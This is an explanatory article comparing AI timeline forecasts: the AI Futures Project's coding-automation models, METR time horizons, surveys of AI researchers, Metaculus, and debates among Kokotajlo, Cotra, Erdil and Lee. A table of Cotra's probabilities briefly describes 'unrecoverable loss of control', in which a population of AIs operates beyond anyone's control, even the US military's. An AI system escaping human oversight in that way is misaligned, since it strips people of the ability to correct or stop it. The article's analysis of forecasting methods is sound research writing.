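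The doublings get faster in 38% of the model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model. By the forecasters' own figures, AC could start an intelligence explosion or only bring a large productivity gain at a software company.

### Time horizons as a measure of coding

To estimate when AC will arrive, the model needs a compute requirement. Cotra and Davidson based theirs on the brain. The AI Futures Project first used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives AI systems programming tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time.

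The forecasters project how the time horizon grows with effective compute and choose the horizon at which they would count an AI as an AC. The effective compute needed to reach that horizon is the requirement, and the rest of the model estimates when a developer will have that much.

The choice of horizon is a guess. Kokotajlo asked in December 2025 whether a horizon of one month was enough for AC or whether it would need a hundred years. Going from one month to a hundred years takes 10.2 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the longer requirement would delay AC by about three years and five months.

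In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his own requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change brings his AC date forward by about six months, at most a third of the year and a half by which he moved it. His other reasons were new measurements of the trend. The full year and a half therefore does not reflect faster AI progress alone.

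METR's researchers don't think their data can determine the right horizon. All the tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months also involves collaboration. METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who works for three years with a manager's usual feedback, or could do the job with no help at all. METR concludes that there is "no right answer", because none of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

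The shape of the trend is another guess. If AI will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which never happens under steady exponential growth. The forecasters therefore usually assume that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that the next doubling takes four months. If each doubling after that is 10% shorter than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. With a 5% reduction, this takes 80 months, and with a 20% reduction, it takes 20.

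METR warned that the model is highly sensitive to this parameter and that there is little data on it. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, replacing the accelerating trend with a plain exponential moved the AC forecast five years later, to 2034. A plain exponential that doubled every four months, the trend's apparent recent pace, gave 2030.

A company's real work may also be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's benchmark suggests. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or projections of METR's trend implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and everyday work has fewer of these. Naam's data include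 little from Anthropic, which had published less, so they may not describe the company that is furthest ahead. They are still a good reason to set the required benchmark horizon well above the length of the jobs an AC must do.

### Speed-up and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement. They prefer the one based on coding "uplift", the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They project uplift minus 1, because a factor of 1 means no speed-up.

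Kokotajlo's estimates in August were a speed-up of 2x, an excess that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20x when AC arrives. The calculation is short:

1. The excess in August 2026 is 2 − 1 = 1.
2. The excess at arrival is 20 − 1 = 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings.
4. At five months each, they take 21 months.
5. Counting from the middle of August 2026, AC arrives in late May 2028.

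Before AC arrives, AI assistance speeds engineers up by 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028. Six months before AC, the speed-up would still be less than half the required factor.

The 20x figure is the forecasters' judgement. They lowered it from 32x, the full model's median case, because companies can use AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. The table changes one of the three inputs at a time, and its 10x and 100x rows are only illustrative.

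| Input changed | Time from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| AC arrives at 10x | 16 months | December 2027 |
| AC arrives at 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| AC arrives at 100x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Speed-up is now 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Speed-up is now 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

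Multiplying the arrival level by ten delays the forecast date by 17 months, about as much as a tenfold longer time horizon would. The speed-up method's forecast still varies less, because its plausible arrival levels are closer together than the plausible time horizons, which range from a month to a century.

The less certain input is how much AI speeds up engineers now. A METR study measured a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026, the average answer was 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour in AI research, and the speed-up for coding alone was presumably higher. Kokotajlo uses 2x and treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, which would make AC two years later.

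The doubling time also comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later answers were based on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually far above the company's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower.

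Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, though this wouldn't affect the doubling time much if they always overestimated it by the same amount. The first figure is the median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the growth between them may come from the change of sample and statistic.

In the full model, the forecasters enter the current speed-up and its doubling time, and the model calculates the level at which AI can do every coding task. This removes the explicit 20x, but the forecasters must assume the shape of the curve relating AI's capability to the share of coding tasks it can do. If a few tasks are far harder than the rest, early speed-ups are a poor guide to when AI will manage the last ones.

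The third way to set the requirement uses the leading AI developer's revenue. The forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. They then guess the revenue at which a developer would have just reached AC, and convert the corresponding index score into effective compute.

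In an invented example, the developer earns $50 billion a year and its revenue grows sixfold each year, within the forecasters' five- to sevenfold range for current growth. AC is then 15 months away if it corresponds to $500 billion in annual revenue, and 31 months away if it corresponds to $5 trillion. The revenue at AC is harder to guess than the speed-up, since revenue depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power the company sets aside for customers. A company could also automate its own coding while its customers were still deciding whether to buy.

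All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker than it looks if similar expectations guided their choices.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have subconsciously favoured their existing views when choosing inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple speed-up calculation before setting his inputs for it. All three methods also use the same parts of the model to convert a compute requirement into a date, so an error there would shift all three results together.

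The requirement is still an amount of effective compute, as it was for Cotra. But the forecasters now write that the idea that a single training compute number determines capability seems "increasingly fraught", and their website shows the ECI by default.

### Five years' difference for the same milestone

The December 2025 model also dates the old SC milestone, so the two models can be compared on that endpoint. With Lifland's median parameters, the time-horizon version of the *AI 2027* model gave January 2027 if the horizon's growth accelerated and September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project treats the accelerating version as the closer match to the new model, which makes the difference about five years. It divides that difference roughly as follows.

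| Change to the model | Effect on the SC date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up of research by AI before SC | 2 years later |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments included as an input | 1 year later |

Part of the first change corrects a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, the forecasters unknowingly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research work, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But discoveries get harder to find, so a company has to keep increasing its effort just to maintain the same rate of progress.

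The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before reaching SC. If AI had covered half the orders of magnitude of effective compute between the present and SC, the model assigned it half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if an SC made research nine times as fast, AI at the halfway point would make it three times as fast. About half of the overestimate came from a bug in this step, and the rest from using a more optimistic method.

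Evidence about AI accounts for much less of the five years. About 0.6 of a year comes from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The forecasters left out the strong 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 because their forecasting model uses only 80% horizons.

Another version of the *AI 2027* model, "benchmarks and gaps", added the time needed to get from high benchmark scores to doing the real job, and gave a date of December 2028. The blogger titotal criticized both versions in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, and Lifland said he would make several changes in response.

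In the eight months between the two models, the same group moved its model's date for an unchanged milestone by about five years, mostly by correcting its own assumptions. Two different groups' forecasts could therefore easily differ by five years even if both groups are forecasting the same milestone.

### What the newspapers compared

When the group began writing AI 2027, the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median, Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Newspapers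 nevertheless took 2027 as the old date when they reported in January 2026 that the group had delayed its forecast.

Kokotajlo's median of 2028 made arrival before then less likely than not, but eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the group had predicted autonomous coding "would likely occur by 2027". The AI Futures Project found that articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied the same confidence.

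The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared 2027 with Lifland's result at median parameters, which the model's website showed by default, and presented that result as Kokotajlo's view. They also compared different milestones. In the scenario, superhuman coding and superintelligence both arrive in 2027, while the new model dates each milestone separately. The *Washington Post* also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians for superhuman coding and artificial general intelligence.

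The newspapers were right that the forecast had slipped, but comparing 2027 with the new model's date didn't show by how much. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently published its old medians or its new most likely years. It later changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters first.

### As fast as is technically feasible

Until August 2026, it was also unclear whether the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. The group's supplementary material implied that they did, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed that no such slowdown would happen. The AI Futures Project then announced that all its forecasts are for what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

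The forecasters therefore expect the milestones later than these dates, unless they think a slowdown is impossible. If governments or companies held AI back for three years and AC arrived three years late, the forecast would not have been wrong. Barnett's 2045 date allows for regulation and other disruption, so part of the gap between his date and this group's comes from the condition that no slowdown occurs.

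The change also makes the older forecasts hard to compare with the newer ones. Two forecasters could have given the same date in 2025 even though only one of them allowed for regulation. Because the forecasters didn't write down how much they allowed for it, nobody can now correct for the difference.

### The November 2026 forecast

On 10 November 2026 the group changed its main target again, from AC to SAR, and its dates moved sharply earlier even though SAR is the more demanding target. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expect SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An SAR must also qualify as an AC, so this forecast implies AC by then at the latest. The forecasters give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

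Their biggest single reason was a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That overall speed-up is a much larger effect than the 2x coding speed-up in the August example, because faster coding speeds up only one part of research. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

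The group projected the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line projection of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Projection of the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential projection of the labour speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
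| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method deserves the least trust because it discards almost all the simulations for failing to predict November and relies on the few that succeeded, perhaps by luck. When the forecasters also required a simulation to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

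Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. He agreed with the direction of the new forecasts, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

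The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepted METR's findings on how much AI speeds up AI research, but argued that they give people who expect TED-AI to take much longer no reason to change their minds. Those people often agree that AI research will be automated, but think progress will then depend on collecting data in other fields, which faster AI research doesn't provide. METR's report contains no evidence about that. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments had probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case less of it comes from AI doing the research.

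## How far the date moves when only the milestone or only the forecaster changes

The November 2026 update changed both the milestone and the evidence, so it doesn't show how much each one moved the date. The milestone's effect is easier to see when the same people date several milestones at the same time, and the forecaster's effect when several people date the same milestone.

### Every task and every occupation

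The widest gaps between milestones come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those invited took part.

Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when the same is true of every occupation. For both, participants had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. The 1,714 answers about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the 774 answers about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116.

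The research group AI Impacts began this series in 2016 and published a fourth round in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the organisers collected the answers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 of them.

| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
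| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These gaps are strange because the two milestones are nearly the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all four rounds the researchers as a group put it more than half a century later. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why.

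### How much of that gap comes from the wording

The gap may have more to do with how the surveyors asked than with what researchers believe, since the two sets of questions differed by more than one word. Before dating the automation of all occupations, participants dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and dated that too. Someone who has just predicted that archaeologists won't be automatable until 2120 can hardly answer 2050 for all occupations. The participants who dated tasks weren't asked these preliminary questions. They were also the only ones told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which probably made their dates a little earlier.

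Even for a single milestone, the date depended a lot on how the question was asked. Half of the participants estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

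The method of combining answers can also turn a modest difference in responses into a large difference in the median date. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. Suppose, as an invented example, that 55 out of 100 respondents are sure a milestone will arrive between 2035 and 2060, and the other 45 are sure it will arrive after 2150. The average curve reaches 50% shortly before 2060, when the 55 are 91% sure the milestone will have arrived. If a change of wording moves six people to the later group, only 49 remain in the earlier one, and the average can't reach 50% until after 2150, more than 90 years later.

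Real answers are less polarised than this, but Grace and colleagues found that they varied widely. The gap between the two milestones is also much smaller at the early end of the curves. Participants gave a 10% chance of reaching the every-task milestone by 2027 and the every-occupation milestone by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the medians.

Few participants are likely to have had a settled view before the survey, since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues count the effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. As a third approach, they asked participants how far their own fields had come toward human-level performance since they started working in them, and projected that pace forward. This gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from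 the 93 years for every occupation.

So the objection is probably right about most of the gap, and 69 years is a poor estimate of how long the last jobs will outlast the last tasks. But a difference caused by wording doesn't show which answer is wrong. The later date may be the better considered one, because a researcher thinking about surgeons may remember obstacles, such as clumsy robot hands or the harm an error can do, that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

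Changes between rounds are better evidence, since the wording stayed much the same. The date for AI to do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by December 2024. Grace and colleagues added four venues in 2023, but participants from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. Portfolio notes that the latest answers were more than 18 months old when the organisers published them, and that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in these venues.

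### Milestones a few years apart

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions from volunteers, put their milestones much closer together. In late July 2026, the site listed a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", from about 1,900.

Both questions require a single system to pass several tests. The weak version requires it to pass a Turing test, score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, solve a set of common-sense language puzzles, and learn to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version requires it to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, score highly on academic and programming benchmarks, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The forecasters expect the harder tests and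 the robot to take about four more years. Forecasts for a single milestone have shifted by more than that. According to Grace and colleagues, the Metaculus median for human-level AI moved eight years earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

The members of the AI Futures Project have dated both the automation of coding and TED-AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project gives their medians:

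| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Coding milestone | TED-AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | April 2025 | SC, 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AC, late 2029 | December 2030 | about 1 year |
| Lifland | January 2026 | AC, about 2032 | January 2035 | 2 to 3 years |

In April 2025, Lifland set his gap by adding a year to his coding date. By January 2026 he had the AI Futures Model for this stretch, but he adjusted both of its dates. He put AC about a year and a half later than the model did, to allow for things it might have missed. He put TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI that automates hardware research and the wider economy. With his parameters, the model's gap was five to six years, which was three years longer than his own and about twice as long.

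In later revisions, Kokotajlo moved his AC forecast earlier, to around mid-2028. In the November 2026 update, the forecasters who put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 above 50% expected it to arrive at most months after SAR.

In January 2026 Cotra published probabilities for four milestones by the end of that year:

| Milestone | Her test | Probability by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research | If the leading company fired its whole technical staff, progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% | 10% |
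| TED-AI | Beats the world's leading expert in any domain at long-term goals, at similar cost and speed | 5% |
| Self-sufficient AI | If all humans died, the AIs could survive and keep growing their own population | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | A population of AIs operates outside anyone's control, and even the US military could not destroy it or regain control | 0.5% |

These are one-year probabilities and can't be turned directly into dates, but they imply something about the gap between automated AI research and TED-AI. Cotra's main route to TED-AI by the end of 2026 runs through the automation of AI research in the middle of the year. If that is nearly the only route, she gives TED-AI about even odds of arriving before the year ends once research is automated. Those odds imply a gap of about six months if automation is equally likely at any time in the year, and a shorter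 one if it is more likely to come late. This applies only to the unlikely worlds in which AI research is automated by the end of 2026, where AI progress is also fastest.

Her numbers are judgements. In her forecast for the previous year, 2025, she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but underestimated AI revenue, expecting about $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion.

### Why some gaps are years and others decades

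Forecasters who put their milestones a year or two apart nearly always expect the earlier one to speed up the next. Most participants in Grace and colleagues' survey expected this less strongly. Their median answers gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that it would exist after thirty years. Interpolating linearly between those answers gives a 50% chance after about 24 years. Lifland, whose definition of superintelligence (ASI) differs only slightly from the survey's, thought it more likely than not to follow within three years of AC, an easier milestone than high-level machine intelligence.

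Including physical work in the milestone also widens the gaps between dates. Cotra now tries to avoid the term AGI and, in a separate post, proposes self-sufficient AI as a more concrete target. To meet it, AIs would have to be able to run power plants, mine quartz, make it into chips and repair the robots that do all this, even if a plague killed everyone. The milestone depends on people having installed the robots as well as on what AI could do in principle. Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay widespread use within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years after AI becomes capable enough.

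Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects a much longer delay. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra discuss a weaker milestone, AI that could run a whole society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could cost-effectively do everything that people do. Nearly all of the difference between the two milestones is physical labour.

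When a milestone is vaguely defined, some specialists can conclude that it has already been reached. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, but only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed. The poll is too small to establish a date, but it shows that some specialists think AGI has arrived under a definition close to those that others expect to be met in the 2030s.

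### One question with answers of 4, 13 and 40 years

In November 2023, Oliver Habryka published *AI Timelines*, a written conversation he moderated between Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. To make sure they were disagreeing about the same thing, Habryka asked all three when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, or roughly 2027, 2037 and the early 2060s.

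Kokotajlo and Cotra disagree less than the nine-year gap between their medians suggests. Both reasoned from compute, starting from Cotra's report and Davidson's takeoff model, and both expected the first transformative systems to be agents built from language models. Cotra said they differed by about a factor of two on the probability of Kokotajlo's median scenario. She gave roughly a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs within three or four years, and he gave about 50%. A forecaster who gives 25% by 2027 and spreads the next 25% over the following decade has a median in the late 2030s, so in this case a twofold difference in one probability produced a nine-year difference in the medians.

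Much of the timing depended on how much computing power was ready to buy. In 2023 developers could still scale up quickly by spending more on existing chips. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, after which growth would slow because it would depend on new data centres and chip factories. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before that slowdown, and Cotra thought it would probably arrive after. The slowdown therefore put their median dates further apart than the difference in their compute requirements would have if growth had continued at the earlier pace.

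Their requirements differed by a few orders of magnitude, according to Kokotajlo. He put less weight on comparisons with the brain, and he thought that training on short tasks would teach a model nearly everything it needed, with long tasks as a "cherry on top". He suggested that 100 million examples of million-second tasks might be enough alongside 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment. Cotra largely agreed by 2023. She still expected to need more scale and more tinkering, because language models were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on strange or hostile inputs. She didn't think that either weakness was fatal, but nearly every doubt about whether something will take only four years is a reason to expect it to take longer.

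They also disagreed about how useful an automated engineer would be. Kokotajlo guessed that OpenAI could improve algorithms about ten times faster with an AI that did an engineer's job remotely and thought at ten times human speed. Cotra expected companies to need time to rearrange their work around such systems before they saw a speed-up that large. She pointed out that AI products in 2023 were about as good as she had naively expected them to be in 2021.

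### Why Erdil was so much later

Erdil said that if he were sure Davidson's model was basically right, he would agree with Cotra on the question about remote jobs. But he gave only a 50% chance that he would look back in thirty years and find that the model had captured all or most of the relevant considerations. If it hadn't, he knew of no other clear path to AGI, so he assumed the long timescales of technologies that people think are possible but have no concrete plan to build.

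His median is the average of two cases, one where the model is right and one where it is wrong. For example, if the chance of arrival by 2063 were 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, the average would be 50%, though these figures are illustrative and not his. He also gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. These late outcomes separate his forecast from Cotra's, since he forecasts the same target and gives her model a 50% chance of being right.

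Erdil and Kokotajlo allowed for unexpected delays differently. Erdil multiplied his timelines, in the spirit of Hofstadter's law, which holds that things take longer than expected even after one allows for the law. Kokotajlo replied that this makes sense for plans made up of steps but not for trends, since nobody halves the slope of decades of steady improvement in chips because projects run late. He doubled the time only in his shortest scenarios. He said he could easily imagine AGI in 2025 and had moved his median to 2027 to allow for delays.

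All three could name evidence that would bring their views closer together. Erdil said he would move substantially toward Cotra's view if an AI trained on platform and adventure games became decent at its first shooting game after an hour of play. Cotra leaned slightly against seeing anything like this in the next several years, but she still thought, as she had in 2022, that AI could speed up AI research without it.

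Kokotajlo also wrote a six-stage scenario that ends with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. For every stage, each forecaster gave the probability of AGI by 2027 if the world got that far.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a bigger model than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: the model becomes a popular general-purpose assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
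| Early 2025: a still bigger model plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions of people treat the AI as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: the AI does nearly all of its developer's research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised Cotra, who had read the stage differently. He took it to mean an AI that could do practically all the work of running an AI company, which he would already count as AGI. She took it to mean an AI that did the machine learning research while people managed it. He said that on her reading he would be far below 95% and might hardly change his mind at all. The target was therefore not quite the same for all three specialists, although their conversation was set up to hold it fixed.

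At the start, Cotra also suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to focus on a weaker endpoint because of sociological views she didn't share. Asking everyone about remote jobs should have removed this difference, but she thought it was hard to remove completely. They also treated deliberate slowdowns differently. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies wouldn't delay things by more than a year, while Cotra counted regulation and public scrutiny among a long tail of reasons things could be slow.

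In comments they added to the same page about a year later, Cotra's forecast had moved much earlier, Kokotajlo's had stayed at 2027, and Erdil's had gone from 40 years to 30. Cotra's main reason was that AI's performance on programming tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. Erdil was surprised by revenue growth, but he thought progress on acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks was still on his original trend.

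His forecast of intermediate events was too slow. In his median world, AI would perhaps win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and individual companies would earn around $30 billion a year after ten. Cotra notes that models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualized revenue of $30.5 billion that December. This counts against his scenario for the 2020s, but less against his median, which depends mostly on what happens if scaling stops being enough.

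### Forecasters who moved closer together

Kokotajlo and Lifland have both spent years forecasting when AGI, which they now equate with TED-AI, will arrive. The record of their forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 shows how far apart two people can be on the same milestone, and how quickly that gap can change.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
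| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |

The earliest entries are rough. Lifland's 2060 was his date for transformative AI, based on probabilities he borrowed from Karnofsky. He also discounted the opinions of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted people who expected AI soon. In 2022 he concluded that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for general knowledge, and he moved his date ten years earlier.

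Most of the convergence came from changes in Lifland's forecast. Kokotajlo's large move was before the table starts, when his date went from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. The 2050 date is reconstructed from a single probability, and the 2030 date was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

Forecasters moved their dates in response to other people's views as well as new evidence. Lifland says he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because he was convinced by an argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. People who work together and read each other's arguments will probably converge, so a three- or four-year difference between them understates how widely informed people disagree. The dates given by Cotra, Kokotajlo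 and Erdil, who worked at three different organisations, spanned 36 years.

### A 10-year forecast and a 50-year forecast for self-sufficient AI

Cotra and Lee disagree by about as much over self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving.

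Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if the necessary cognitive abilities existed within ten years, but he doubts that there will be enough robot bodies. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out isn't economically useful, however intelligent it is. Even after someone builds a working prototype with all the characteristics of a human, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable copies. He had visited a company that ran delivery robots on pavements, found that they worked well and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere.

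Cotra thinks robots are held back mostly by weak AI, as self-driving cars were. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, which better AI could put to use. She also expects people to automate the physical and software sides of AI production in parallel, since chip factories can't keep up with demand and anyone who could expand them would profit. She also gives weight to a route that needs no humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory work on tiny self-replicating machines.

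Lee's other argument is about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

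They agree on watching how many humanoid robots manufacturers build, what the robots cost and how often they break. Cotra would also like a count of the people needed to keep the AI industry running, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If her timeline is right, that number should fall over the next few years.

### What Anthropic predicted

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that each work faster than a person and outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Greenblatt tried to turn this into a forecast that could fail, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. On his reading, powerful AI could do three things:

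- advance AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do now
- do virtually all the remote research work of any single company or laboratory in most of the relevant sciences
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the prediction as false.

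Greenblatt also had to guess what probability Anthropic had in mind. In a blog post, the company wrote "we expect" powerful AI by that date, which suggests more than 50%. In its formal submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" then, which is compatible with 25%. Greenblatt assumed about 50% and put his own probability at 6%. The ambiguity in Anthropic's wording alone makes any comparison between the two forecasts uncertain by a factor of two.

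Greenblatt's 6% reflects two separate disagreements. He doubted that AI would automate engineering at AI companies by the end of 2026, because this required much faster progress than the trends then implied. METR's trend pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by that date. He also doubted that powerful AI would follow quickly. Even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, and that the gap might be one to four years. Engineers who worked ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

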